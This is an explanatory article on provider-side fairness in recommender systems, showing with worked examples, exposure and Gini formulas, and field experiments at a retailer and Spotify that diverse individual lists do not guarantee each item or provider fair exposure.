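# Provider-side fairness in recommendation: why diverse lists do not guarantee each item a fair chance

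## Providers, items and exposure

A recommender system is software that chooses a short list of items for each user from a catalog too large for anyone to look through. The items may be songs on a music service, products in a shop or adverts on a job site. Each item has a provider, the person or firm that supplies it and gains when a user picks it. A provider may have one item in the catalog or thousands. Researchers have long judged recommenders mainly by how well their lists suit users. Provider-side fairness is the study of how those lists divide users' attention among providers.

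### How a recommender fills a list

*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The system records each user's ratings, views or clicks, and uses these histories to estimate a score for how relevant each item is to each user. It then sorts the items by score and shows the user the top k, where k might be 10. In the dominant approach, collaborative filtering, the scores are based only on behavior and not on descriptions of the users or items. Roughly, a song scores highly for a user if people with similar histories have played it.

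If the cut-off k is 10, a song that ranks eleventh for each of a million users appears in none of their lists, even though it scores very well for all of them. The basic procedure also fills each user's list separately, without counting how often an item has appeared across users. Many of the fairness methods that researchers have since proposed use re-ranking, changing the order or content of the lists after the base recommender has scored the items.

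### Consumers, providers and the platform

The vocabulary for discussing providers' interests draws heavily on a short workshop paper, *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017). The paper starts from the observation that a recommender usually helps to bring about a transaction, so more than one party has a stake in it. It offers a classification and a few suggested designs, but reports no experiments.

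Burke named three parties. Consumers receive the recommendations. Providers supply the recommended objects "or otherwise stand behind" them, and gain from the consumer's choice. The platform is the company or organization that built the recommender, and it benefits when the matches succeed, often by taking a share of the sale. It has to keep both consumers and providers. A job seeker who gets poor suggestions will ignore them or go to another site, and an employer whose adverts never reach good candidates will post them elsewhere. Burke acknowledged that the system should ultimately maximize the platform's own utility, and that the other parties' interests count through their effect on it.

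Burke sorted recommenders by whether fairness is a concern for consumers, providers, or both. A bank that recommends its own credit cards only has to consider fairness to consumers, since it is the only provider. A home rental site may have to consider both. It may want minority applicants to see properties like those that white applicants see, and minority landlords to get well-qualified tenants at the same rate as white landlords.

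Burke's main example of provider-side fairness was Kiva, a charity website where members, largely in the United States, fund small loans to entrepreneurs in poorer countries. Kiva had no personalized recommender at the time, so Burke imagined one. Kiva's members are in effect donors and get no direct benefit from the site, so Burke saw no question of fairness toward them. Kiva's partners, the local organizations that pass on the loan requests, do have a stake. Members have known biases about whom they lend to, and Kiva might well want capital to reach its partners fairly despite those biases.

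The provider in this example could be either the partner organization or the borrower. Burke took it to be the partner organization. *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness* (2019) also uses Kiva, but defines the providers as the borrowers. The choice matters because a large partner could receive its full share of attention while some of its borrowers' loan requests were never shown to anyone.

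Burke's commercial example was Etsy, an online marketplace for craft goods. A recommender that learns from past behavior has little data on new sellers, because they have had few shoppers. Etsy may still want them to get a reasonable share of recommendations, so that a few established shops do not dominate the market. Its business model gives it a reason to do this even if no law requires it.

Sellers may not be asking for fairness. The survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that consumers and providers may each want the best outcome for themselves, and that a supplier will usually be content as long as likely buyers see its products. A shop that appears in many lists has no reason to complain, even if other shops appear in few. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the large majority of research dealt with only one side.

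Burke also stressed that providers, unlike consumers, are passive. A consumer can open the app and ask for recommendations, but a provider has to wait for a suitable user to arrive. Burke's example was a minority-owned business with a job vacancy. The right candidate may visit the site only rarely. If the system does not recognize the opportunity during that visit, the business loses it, and checking afterwards that the list looked reasonable does not recover it.

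Some platforms now sell providers a little influence over their exposure. With Discovery Mode, Spotify's promotional tool for music, an artist or label selects songs, and Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms behind its personalized listening sessions. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode* page, the signal makes a recommendation more likely but doesn't guarantee one. It can take effect only when a listener starts a session. Spotify says it takes a 30% commission on the recording royalties that the selected songs earn in those sessions, and that artist teams need at least 25,000 monthly listeners to run their own campaigns. In *Dance to My Tune!*, the economists Gambato and Sandrini (2025) treat the arrangement as paid visibility. In their theoretical model, the platform uses it to promote whatever music costs it least to stream.

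### Counting exposure

Exposure is the attention that an item receives from its places in users' lists. Simply counting the lists would be one way to measure it, but people look mostly at the top few places and much less at the rest, a tendency that researchers call position bias. Most measures therefore give each place a weight that falls with its rank. A very common choice is

w(rank) = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

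which gives 1 for the first place, 0.63 for the second and 0.29 for the tenth. By this reckoning one appearance at the top of a list is worth about three and a half appearances at the bottom of a list of ten. The formula is a convention borrowed from a standard measure of ranking quality, which discounts relevant results by the same factor when they appear low down. Nobody supposes that it describes every app. Some researchers use models of how users browse instead, and if every place has weight 1 the measure goes back to a plain count of lists.

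An item's exposure is the sum of its weights over all the users whose lists contain it:

exposure(item) = sum, over those users, of w(rank of the item in the user's list)

Suppose a song ranks first in two users' lists, second in one and tenth in four, and appears in no others. Its exposure is 2 × 1 + 0.63 + 4 × 0.29, or about 3.8.

The position weights in a full list of ten add up to about 4.54, whatever the list contains. A service that gives one such list to each of a million users therefore has about 4.54 million units of exposure to distribute, whichever algorithm it uses. One item can gain exposure only if others lose it. Exposure raises questions of fairness that accuracy does not, because providers cannot all have the top place, whereas every user can in principle have a good list at once.

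Two papers from 2026 calculate a provider's exposure from its items in different ways. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sums the exposure of all the provider's items. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) averages it over those items, so catalog size alone does not determine the result. Suppose a label has 200 songs that each receive 1 unit of exposure, and a singer has one song that receives 20. The label has ten times the singer's exposure by the sum, but only a twentieth of it by the average. The sum is probably closer to what a provider earns, while the average better reflects the chance each item gets. A claim that a system treats providers equally means little unless it specifies which measure it uses.

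### What a place in a list is worth

The link between exposure and income is unusually clear in music streaming, because services pay by the play. *Driving Music Demand in the Age of Streaming* (Wlömert, Papies and van Heerde, 2025) examined 200,455 cases in which a song joined a single Spotify playlist and later left it, and compared each song's streams with those of a similar control song. On average, the listing raised a song's worldwide streams by 8.5%, and they stayed about 4% higher after the song left the playlist.

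The gains varied widely around the averages. *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand*, UNSW BusinessThink's account of the study, reports a lift of 21.6% for the most-followed fifth of playlists and none for the least-followed fifth. In simulated revenue over 90 days, that came to about US$1,997 and US$77 respectively. Songs in the top ten slots gained 13.4%, while songs further down gained 8%. Songs that had previously been on the fewest playlists gained 14.6%, more than four times as much as those that had been on the most. Exposure therefore seems to bring the largest relative gains to songs that have had the least of it.

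Record labels and other curators compile many of these playlists, so the study is evidence about the value of a playlist spot, not about how a personalized recommender behaves. The revenue figures also depend on assumed payout rates and on contracts that differ between artists. But the comparison with control songs makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to songs that were already gaining popularity.

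A small difference in attention can decide whether a track with few streams earns anything. Since April 2024, Spotify has required a track to have at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to share in recording royalties (*Track monetization eligibility*). Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counted 253 million tracks on streaming services worldwide. About 88% of them had 1,000 streams or fewer over the year, and 120.5 million had ten or fewer. These figures measure listening, not exposure. A track with no streams may have appeared in many lists without being played, or it may never have appeared in one.

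A provider's income depends on more than exposure. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) examines creators who earn money from subscribers on Patreon, a site that brings them few new followers. It describes a creator's earnings there as the product of three quantities: the attention the creator gets on an outside platform such as YouTube, the rate at which that attention turns into paying subscribers, and the revenue per subscriber. Earnings were highly concentrated among a few creators. However, the data cover only earnings, not the three quantities separately, and the paper describes the platforms' algorithms as a plausible cause, not an established one. Because the three quantities are multiplied, a provider whom no user sees earns nothing, however good the work is.

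### Diverse lists and a fair chance

One apparent remedy is to make the lists more varied. Whether this helps depends on the difference between list diversity and catalog coverage, which everyday talk of "diversity" tends to blur. List diversity is how much the items on one user's list differ from each other, say in genre or country of origin. Catalog coverage is the share of the catalog's items that appear in at least one user's list, so measuring it requires looking at every list the system has produced.

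Provider fairness also has a group form and an individual form. Group provider fairness constrains the total or average exposure of a named group, such as all the minority-owned businesses that advertise on a job site. Individual provider fairness constrains the exposure of each provider or item, regardless of group. Researchers disagree about how much exposure each should get. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) uses an equal chance of exposure for all providers as its standard, while other researchers want exposure to follow merit, which in practice usually means an item's estimated relevance to users.

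Burke considered whether a platform could help providers by using existing algorithms that make lists more diverse while keeping accuracy at a certain level. The platform would treat a protected group's items as a separate class and require lists that mix the classes. But Burke noted that this "does not guarantee that any given item is recommended fairly". The system can show everyone the same diverse items, so that every list meets the diversity requirement while providers outside that fixed selection get no recommendations, including those in the protected group.

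A diversity rule applies to each list separately, while an item's exposure is summed over all the lists, so a system can satisfy the rule in every list without guaranteeing a particular song or shop any minimum exposure. Burke equated the gap between list diversity and catalog coverage with the gap between group and individual fairness, though this comparison is open to question. Burke thought that closing the gap would require a system to manage recommendation opportunities as they arrive, perhaps by having providers bid for them out of a fixed budget.

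## How diverse lists can leave most of the catalog unseen

A small made-up service is enough to check Burke's point that a recommender can show everyone the same diverse items. The service has 1,000 users, each of whom gets one list of ten items. Its catalog has 100 items, 20 in each of five genres, and each item has its own provider. All ten places in a list count equally, so an item's exposure is the number of lists it appears in. The lists have 10,000 places in total, an average of 100 per item.

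### Formulas for lists and catalogs

The usual measure of list diversity is the average difference between two items in the list:

list diversity = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs of items in the list) / (k(k − 1)/2)

Here k is the length of the list, k(k − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, and d(i, j) is how different items i and j are, from 0 to 1. Researchers then average the result over all users. According to *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (2022), Bradley and Smyth were already averaging over pairs in 2001. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, list many choices for d, which may depend on genre, users' ratings or the numerical representations that a model has learned. In the example, d is 1 if two items have different genres and 0 if they have the same genre.

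For catalog coverage, *Diversely Regularized Matrix Factorization for Accurate and Aggregately Diversified Recommendation* (2022) gives the standard formula:

coverage = (number of different items in all the lists combined) / (number of items in the catalog)

An item counts the same here whether it appears once or a thousand times. The Gini coefficient does take the number of appearances into account. To calculate it, sort the n items from the least exposure to the most, and let E_j be the exposure of the jth item in that order. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives this formula:

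Gini = (sum over j of (2j − n − 1) × E_j) / (n × sum over j of E_j)

The factor 2j − n − 1 is negative for the less exposed half of the catalog and positive for the more exposed half. With 100 items, it ranges from −99 to 99. If every item has the same exposure, the negative and positive terms cancel, so the Gini coefficient is 0.

The sum has to include the items that nobody saw. If a service shows only ten items, all equally often, a sum over those ten gives a Gini coefficient of 0, however large the catalog is. Zhao and colleagues get slightly higher values because they divide by n − 1, while the formula above divides by n. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat unseen items the same way and use the same divisor.

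### Three recommenders for one catalog

System A shows every user the same ten items, two from each genre. Of the 45 pairs in the list, 5 are of the same genre and 40 are of different genres, so list diversity is 40/45, or 0.89, the highest possible for ten items from five genres. But coverage is only 10%, and 90 of the 100 providers get no exposure. The ten items that do appear have an exposure of 1,000 each, and their factors in the Gini formula (81, 83 and so on up to 99) add up to 900. The Gini coefficient is therefore 900 × 1,000 / (100 × 10,000) = 0.90. These are the lowest coverage and the highest Gini coefficient possible with lists of ten.

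System B gives each user ten items from a single genre. Each genre goes to 200 users, of whom 100 get its first ten items and 100 get the other ten, so every item appears in 100 lists. List diversity is 0, coverage is 100% and the Gini coefficient is 0. Every provider gets the same exposure, though users might well find the lists dull.

List diversity and coverage can also both be low or both be high. If everyone gets the same ten items from one genre, both are low. If each user gets two items from each genre, and the service rotates the items so that each one appears in 100 lists, list diversity is 0.89, coverage is 100% and the Gini coefficient is 0. So any combination of high and low values is possible, and diverse lists neither prevent nor ensure even exposure.

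System C is a small change to System A. Each of the 90 unseen items now appears in one user's list, where it replaces an item of its own genre. Every list still has two items from each genre, so list diversity stays at 0.89. Coverage jumps from 10% to 100%. But if the original ten items share the loss equally, each still appears in 991 lists, and the Gini coefficient barely moves:

Gini = (900 × 991 − 900 × 1) / (100 × 10,000) = 0.891

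| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List diversity | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Catalog coverage | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient of exposure | 0.90 | 0 | 0.891 |
| Exposure of the least-shown item | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Exposure of the most-shown item | 1,000 | 100 | 991 |

System C has full coverage, yet some providers get 991 times the exposure of others. Coverage is therefore too weak a test of whether each provider gets a fair chance, although Burke equated it with individual provider fairness.

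*From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses a stricter definition of coverage, counting an item only if it appears at least five times. By that rule, System C's coverage drops back to 10%. However, if System C showed each of the 90 items five times, they would all count as covered, and its Gini coefficient would still be about 0.86.

High coverage and high inequality also occur together in real data. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) measured exposure for 20 combinations of product category and base model. The original top-ten lists covered 83% of the catalog on average, but exposure had a Gini coefficient of 0.78. The paper's method reduced coverage and made exposure more unequal in 16 of the 20 cases, and the paper notes that accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this.

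### Repetition across users

Averaging list diversity over users does not reveal the repetition in System A, because the average uses only each list's diversity score, not which items the list contains. A thousand identical lists can have the same average diversity as a thousand lists with no items in common.

This is true of any recommender and any definition of difference between items. If a service gives every user a copy of its most diverse list, average list diversity rises or stays the same, while coverage falls to the ten items on that list. A finer measure of difference, such as one that also considers artist or tempo, would give System B's lists some diversity, but it would not prevent a service from giving every user the same list.

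Coverage and the Gini coefficient have the opposite limitation, because they depend only on how often each item appears, not on which items appear together. System B gives users a single genre and the rotated two-per-genre system gives them all five, but the two systems have identical exposure counts, so no measure based on those counts can distinguish them.

No real service is likely to give everyone exactly the same list, but a standard benchmark in the field does. It recommends the most popular items to all users, and researchers often find it hard to beat on accuracy. Adding only a diversity rule to such a system would produce something very like System A. Even personalized recommendations can converge. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* points out that they can lead each person to new products while leading many people to the same ones.

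### Aggregate diversity in the literature

*Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity* (Adomavicius and Kwon, 2011) distinguishes the individual diversity of one user's list from aggregate diversity across all users. It notes that most earlier studies had dealt with individual diversity. The paper measures aggregate diversity by counting the different items that appear across all users' top-N lists. Dividing that count by the size of the catalog gives catalog coverage.

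Their reasons were largely commercial and did not include fairness to filmmakers. Recommending less popular products might increase their sales, and a company such as Netflix could save money if customers rented films that cost less to license than new releases.

*Improving aggregate recommendation diversity using ranking-based techniques* (Adomavicius and Kwon, 2012) explored ways of re-ranking items to raise aggregate diversity. One technique takes the items whose predicted rating for a user is above some threshold, say 4.5 stars out of five, and puts those with the lowest predicted ratings first. The user should still like the items near the top of the list, but fewer of those places go to the items with the highest predictions. Raising the threshold protects accuracy but allows less variety across users. Adomavicius and Kwon reported large gains in aggregate diversity with a negligible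 loss of accuracy.

The 2011 paper went further and tried to maximize the number of different items recommended directly. It treats users and items as points in a network and links each user to the items the system predicts are relevant to them. A standard algorithm for finding the largest flow through a network then chooses the recommendations. In tests on film ratings, this method beat the re-ranking technique on both accuracy and aggregate diversity.

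Adomavicius and Kwon defended their simple count by pointing out that, on several real datasets, it correlates strongly with measures that account for the distribution. This is a reasonable defense for comparing ordinary recommenders, but it is less reassuring when an algorithm maximizes the count itself, because showing an item a second time adds nothing to the score. System C scores as well as System B on this measure.

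Burke cited the 2012 article as an example of methods that make individual lists diverse, but the article was about diversity across users. Burke's objection that everyone might get the same items therefore does not apply to it. The article is still open to the objection that an item counts toward this diversity even if it appears only once.

Later papers have repeated the distinction many times, often with an example close to System A, as in *FairMatch* (2020). The survey *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) credits Adomavicius and Kwon with the point, then defines "diversity" as individual diversity for the rest of the survey. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (Yin, Fang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same choice after a similar warning. This definition is convenient for studying users' lists, but a reader who sees only the conclusions could easily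 take an improvement in "diversity" as good news for providers.

*A new system-wide diversity measure for recommendations with efficient algorithms* (2018) considers a third meaning of diversity, namely whether each item reaches a diverse set of users. The ten items in System A do very well on this because they reach everybody.

Surveys generally connect provider fairness with aggregate diversity, not with list diversity. Zhao and colleagues argue that a system that always recommends popular items will have low aggregate diversity, because users' lists overlap. If it recommends more unpopular items, different users will probably get different ones, so aggregate diversity will probably rise as exposure becomes fairer. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't follow that high aggregate diversity means fair exposure. System C has the highest possible aggregate diversity by the simple count,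 and the popular items still get almost all the exposure.

Diversity and fairness can also require different results. Yin and colleagues give the example of a pool of job applicants that is 10% women and 90% men. A system designed for diversity might recommend equal numbers of women and men. Statistical parity, a common standard of group fairness, would require the recommendations to match the pool, so 10% would be women.

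### Similar accuracy, different coverage

A company that tests its recommender only for accuracy may not notice how little of the catalog it shows. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) demonstrated this for dot-product models, a very common type. Such a model represents each user and item as an embedding, a list of d numbers. To score an item for a user, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adds the results. A small d saves memory and computing time.

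Ohsaka and Togashi trained one widely used model of this type with many values of d, on film ratings from MovieLens and product reviews from Epinions. They compared recall, roughly the share of items a user liked that appear in the list, with coverage and the Gini coefficient. Models with larger d could achieve higher coverage and more even exposure. Some pairs of models had almost the same recall but very different coverage or Gini coefficients. A developer who looked only at recall would have good reason to pick the smaller model, which needs less computation.

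The difference grew when the models learned from their own recommendations. In a second experiment, each model started with half of every user's recorded choices and recommended 50 items to each user. Any recommended items that the user had chosen were added to the training data for the next round. On a dataset of about 41,000 songs, the smallest model kept collecting data from users, but only on a small proportion of the songs. The performance gap between small and large models was fairly small in the first round and widened over the next few, so a one-off test would have understated it.

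With d = 1, the model can produce only two rankings, one from most to least popular and the other the reverse. In the 100-item example, two lists of ten can cover at most 20 items. With d = 2, each item is a point on a plane and each user is a direction, and the item farthest in that direction ranks first. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) proves that when a list holds only one item, an item can appear only if its point is a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

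Suppose four items are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, ½). The fourth is inside the triangle formed by the others, so it cannot rank first for any user. But it can rank second, so longer lists give such items a better chance of appearing.

Ohsaka and Togashi also proved that a dot-product model with n items and d numbers per embedding can produce at most n^min(K, 2d) different ordered lists of length K. For 100 items, lists of ten and d = 2, the limit is 100 million out of about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible lists. They attribute the low coverage of small models to this limit.

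The shortage of distinct lists cannot be the whole explanation, because System B covers the entire catalog with only ten. Even with d = 2, if the 100 items were spread around a circle, each would come first for a user whose vector points in its direction. The shortage limits how finely a model can tailor its lists, but when d is greater than 1, it does not force any item out of them.

Their second theorem better explains the cause. If all users rank a set of popular items above a set of obscure ones, then any item with an embedding in a certain region around the popular items must also rank above the obscure ones. This region grows as either set gets larger. The preference for popular items therefore extends to items that resemble them, so fewer lists have room for the rest.

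Later work has put more weight on popularity itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, found that the strongest pattern in several models' scores was almost identical to item popularity. In data from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of interactions but more than 99.7% of a standard model's recommendations. Smaller embeddings made the bias worse, and so did the training process, which learns the popularity pattern first and individual tastes more slowly. Because training also contributes, raising d is only a partial remedy.

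Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, shows that popularity enters the scores even under ideal training. For models trained to predict the next item a user will choose, the best possible score has this form:

score = (how much more likely this user is than average to choose the item, as a logarithm) + log(the item's share of all choices) + a constant for the user

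The middle term is the same for everyone. Suppose one item accounts for 1% of all choices and another for 0.01%. If a user is as likely as average to choose the popular item, they must be 100 times more likely than average to choose the rare one for the two scores to be equal. Given past data, this correctly predicts what people will choose, but those data partly reflect what earlier systems showed them. Using shopping logs from Alibaba, Cheng separated the popularity term from the rest of the score and found a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. So a company can't always raise coverage without losing accuracy, even though two models can have similar accuracy and very different coverage.

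Newer designs may have the same problem. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compared two conventional models with two generative ones, which produce an item's code piece by piece. Language models simulated users over 15 rounds, and the recommenders learned from their responses. Coverage shrank at different speeds, fastest for one of the conventional models, but the Gini coefficient of exposure generally rose for all four. Real users may respond differently, so the result is better evidence about how these models learn than about how quickly exposure would narrow on a real service.

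## Evidence from shops and streaming services

The 100-item example proves that varied lists can occur alongside concentrated exposure, but not that this happens with real customers. Two large field experiments come close to testing it, but they recorded what people bought or played, not what their lists showed. In these studies, "individual diversity" therefore means the variety in one person's purchases or streams, and "aggregate diversity" means how widely everyone's choices spread over the catalog. Much of this research starts from a model published in 2009.

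### How recommendations can concentrate sales

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) begins with a shop that sells only two products, white and black. Customers arrive one at a time and each buys one product. Left alone, a customer picks white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product similar customers have bought more often so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore:

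- p(1 − r) + r while white is ahead
- p(1 − r) while black is ahead

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. Without recommendations, white's share of sales would settle at 70%. With them, the chance of a white sale is 0.85 when white leads and 0.35 when black leads, and white's share settles at one of these two values, depending on chance in the early sales. White ends up with 85% of sales in about 73% of cases. In the other 27%, black ends up with 65%, even though customers would mostly buy white without recommendations. A 65 to 35 split is less lopsided than 70 to 30, but on average recommendations make sales more concentrated, as they do for most values of p and r.

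Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated a market with 50 customers and 50 products, represented as points on a map. Customers prefer products near them but know only some of the products, mainly the mainstream ones in the middle of the map. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that occasion. The simplest recommender finds the customers whose purchases are most similar to a given customer's and recommends the product they have bought most.

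If none of the similar customers has bought a product with little history, its count is zero and the system recommends something else. Customers who don't know about the product can't buy it, so its count stays at zero even if it would suit them perfectly. Meanwhile, the recommended product sells more, which raises its count and makes the system more likely to recommend it again. The system also uses much the same group of people to make recommendations for customers with similar tastes, so it tends to recommend the same product to all of them.

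Over 1,000 runs, the simplest recommender raised the Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81 on average. The average customer knew of slightly more products (6.3 instead of 6.0) but bought fewer different ones (1.5 instead of 1.7).

A second recommender divided each product's count among similar customers by its total sales, to favor less obvious choices. The average customer bought a wider range than before (1.8 products), yet the Gini coefficient rose slightly, to 0.74. Individual diversity increased while aggregate diversity fell, because people were trying products that were new to them but that other people were already buying. Dividing by total sales doesn't help a product that no similar customer has bought, because its score is still zero. The effect was small, though, and in 17% of the runs sales became less concentrated.

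### A randomized test at a retailer

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's top five retailers. The data cover 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users. Most visitors saw no recommendations. The retailer randomly chose 10% of visitors to see a panel on each product page with items that buyers of that product had also bought. Another 10% saw a similar panel based on what people had viewed. Each panel normally showed six products.

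Both panels made sales more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar first calculated Gini coefficients from the sales of narrow subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. With the purchase-based panel, the coefficient rose in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. It rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pets and from 0.85 to 0.90 for movies, music and books, while clothing stayed at 0.74. The view-based panel produced a significant rise in only four departments. When they used single products instead of subcategories, the rise was significant in every department for both panels.

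The variety of each person's purchases did not change consistently, but the test may not have been able to detect a change because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. The experiment provides strong evidence that aggregate diversity fell, but little evidence about whether individuals bought a wider range.

Lee and Hosanagar got a better view of individuals by linking two subcategories whenever some customer had bought from both. Customers shown the purchase-based panel bought from more parts of the shop than the control group did, but many of them moved into the same parts. The best-selling subcategory had links to 61 others with the panel, compared with 43 in the control group, and its share of sales was 5.6% instead of 2.2%. Among films, the leading genre's share was 11 percentage points larger than in the control group.

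Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought 5% more items on average, and even the least popular quarter of subcategories sold more per user than in the control group. But popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share. Suppose a product's sales rise from 10 to 11 while the shop's total rises from 1,000 to 1,200. The product sells 10% more, but its share falls from 1% to 0.92%.

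Whether the supplier is worse off depends on the business. Lee and Hosanagar suggest that higher sales help a producer whose costs fall with volume, while a smaller share hurts one who needs to stay in customers' minds. They advise niche producers not to rely on recommenders to find customers. A publisher might, for example, offer readers of a popular book a discount on its own book on a related subject, so that the system starts to link the two.

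These sales figures are only loosely related to exposure. The panels added places that the control group did not have, so a niche product could gain exposure without any other product losing it, which is not possible on a service with a fixed number of places. Lee and Hosanagar also had no record of which products the panels showed.

### A test at Spotify with the opposite result

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen showed each of them ten suggested podcasts. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographics. Each person in the control group got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and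 country.

Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.90%, mainly because more people tried a podcast. Among listeners, individual diversity was 11.51% lower than in the control group. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, using a score that rises when someone spreads their listening more evenly over more categories. Comparing only listeners is not a clean experiment, because personalization changed who listened, but a separate estimate for people who would have listened with or without personalization also showed a fall.

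The main figure for aggregate diversity, a rise of 5.96%, measures how much listeners' mixes of categories differ from the average mix. A service with just one popular show in each category could score well on it, so it doesn't measure how evenly streams are spread over the catalog. An appendix has a figure that is easier to compare with the retailer's. Among the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, the Gini coefficient of streams fell from 0.692 to 0.642. So personalization spread listening more evenly, at least among those 1,000, while each listener's choices became narrower. This is a mild version of System B, with its single-genre lists.

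| | Lee and Hosanagar | Holtz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control group saw | No recommendations | The ten most popular podcasts in their demographic group |
| Treatment group saw | Products that others bought or viewed along with the current one | Ten podcasts chosen from their music listening |
| Individual diversity | No consistent change | Fell |
| Gini coefficient of sales or streams | Rose | Fell |

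### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the control groups saw different things. The retailer compared recommendations with none, while Spotify compared personalized recommendations with a popularity list. Everyone in the same demographic group of Spotify's control saw the same ten podcasts, much as in System A, so almost any personalization would have spread streams more widely.

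Fleder and Hosanagar's 2009 simulation had already produced both results with a single recommender. The Gini coefficient was 0.72 without recommendations, about 0.81 with the simplest personalized recommender, and 0.85 when everyone saw a list of the five best-selling products. Sales were therefore more concentrated with the personalized recommender than with no recommendations, but less concentrated than with the best-seller list. A platform's claim that its recommender helps lesser-known providers depends on what the recommender replaced.

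Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference to the measures, the algorithms and the settings. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient also moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. The algorithms may matter more. Spotify's suggestions were fixed before the test began, but the retailer's system updated product similarities every three days, so it could learn from sales it had helped cause. Neither experiment tested more than one kind of control group, so the results can't show how much each difference contributed.

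Both tests were also short, and Spotify's effects shrank quickly or vanished once the test ended. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 studies, points out that in such experiments the choices of people who get recommendations can influence people in the control group, so the two groups are never fully separate. At the retailer, the control group also influenced the recommendations, because the algorithm learned from the whole site and about 77% of the users in the data saw no panel. If everyone had seen one, the feedback between recommendations and sales would probably have been stronger.

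### Two simulated years of feedback

Simulations can follow this feedback for longer, but their results depend on assumptions about how people choose. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. They then simulated two years of shopping to compare seven recommenders, which they retrained every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently from a mix of popular, familiar and random products. The researchers varied how often customers used the list, from never to always.

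When customers always used the list, they spread their own purchases more evenly than when they never did. The Gini coefficient of an average customer's purchases was between 11% and 35% lower, depending on the recommender. The gain came mostly from medium and heavy buyers, and light buyers hardly changed. But aggregate diversity fell with most of the recommenders, by up to 28%.

The largest fall came from LightGCN, a model that learns from the network of links between customers and products. When customers relied on it completely, it recommended only the 20 most popular items. Since each list had 20 places, everyone saw the same 20 items, as in System A. None of the seven recommenders or the systems in the two field experiments had a diversity rule, so this evidence doesn't show what such a rule would do.

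NeuMF, a neural network, was the exception. It was the most accurate of the seven and produced the largest gain in individual diversity. As customers used NeuMF more, aggregate diversity fell at first, but it returned to about its level without recommendations when they used NeuMF for every purchase. NeuMF also reduced the overlap between customers' purchases by up to 33%, whereas LightGCN more than doubled it. So, at least in this simulation, recommendations could be accurate without concentrating sales. The result was less encouraging for small providers, because the extra sales of niche items came mainly from people who had already bought them, and these items gained almost no new customers.

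A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening data from the music site Last.fm and questioned the gain in individual diversity. If customers used recommendations at a constant rate, their consumption became less varied over the two years with every recommender. The researchers concluded that the apparent gain was illusory, but this goes too far. The decline happened at every rate they tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations still had clearly more varied listening on Last.fm, though the differences on Amazon were small.

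Aggregate diversity also depended on the setting. Moving from no use to full use of one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, the changes were mild for all the recommenders, and the most popular tracks gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them. Results from a shop may therefore not hold for a music service, even when the algorithm is the same.

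### Recommenders built on language models

Sales and streams depend on both what users see and what they choose. Two papers on language models avoid this problem by counting recommendations instead.

*Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) tested a language model that re-ranks items when the system has little past data. The catalog had 49,157 items, but only three took first place across 500 users, and one of them came first for 49% of the users. In the top ten places, 80% of the exposure went to fewer than 30 items according to one passage of the paper, and to fewer than 150, or about 0.3% of the catalog, according to another.

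The paper reports a Gini coefficient of 0.48 for first places and describes this as halfway between an even spread and one item taking every first place. Three items out of 49,157 would give a value above 0.99 under the formula that includes unseen items, so the counts are more informative here than the coefficient.

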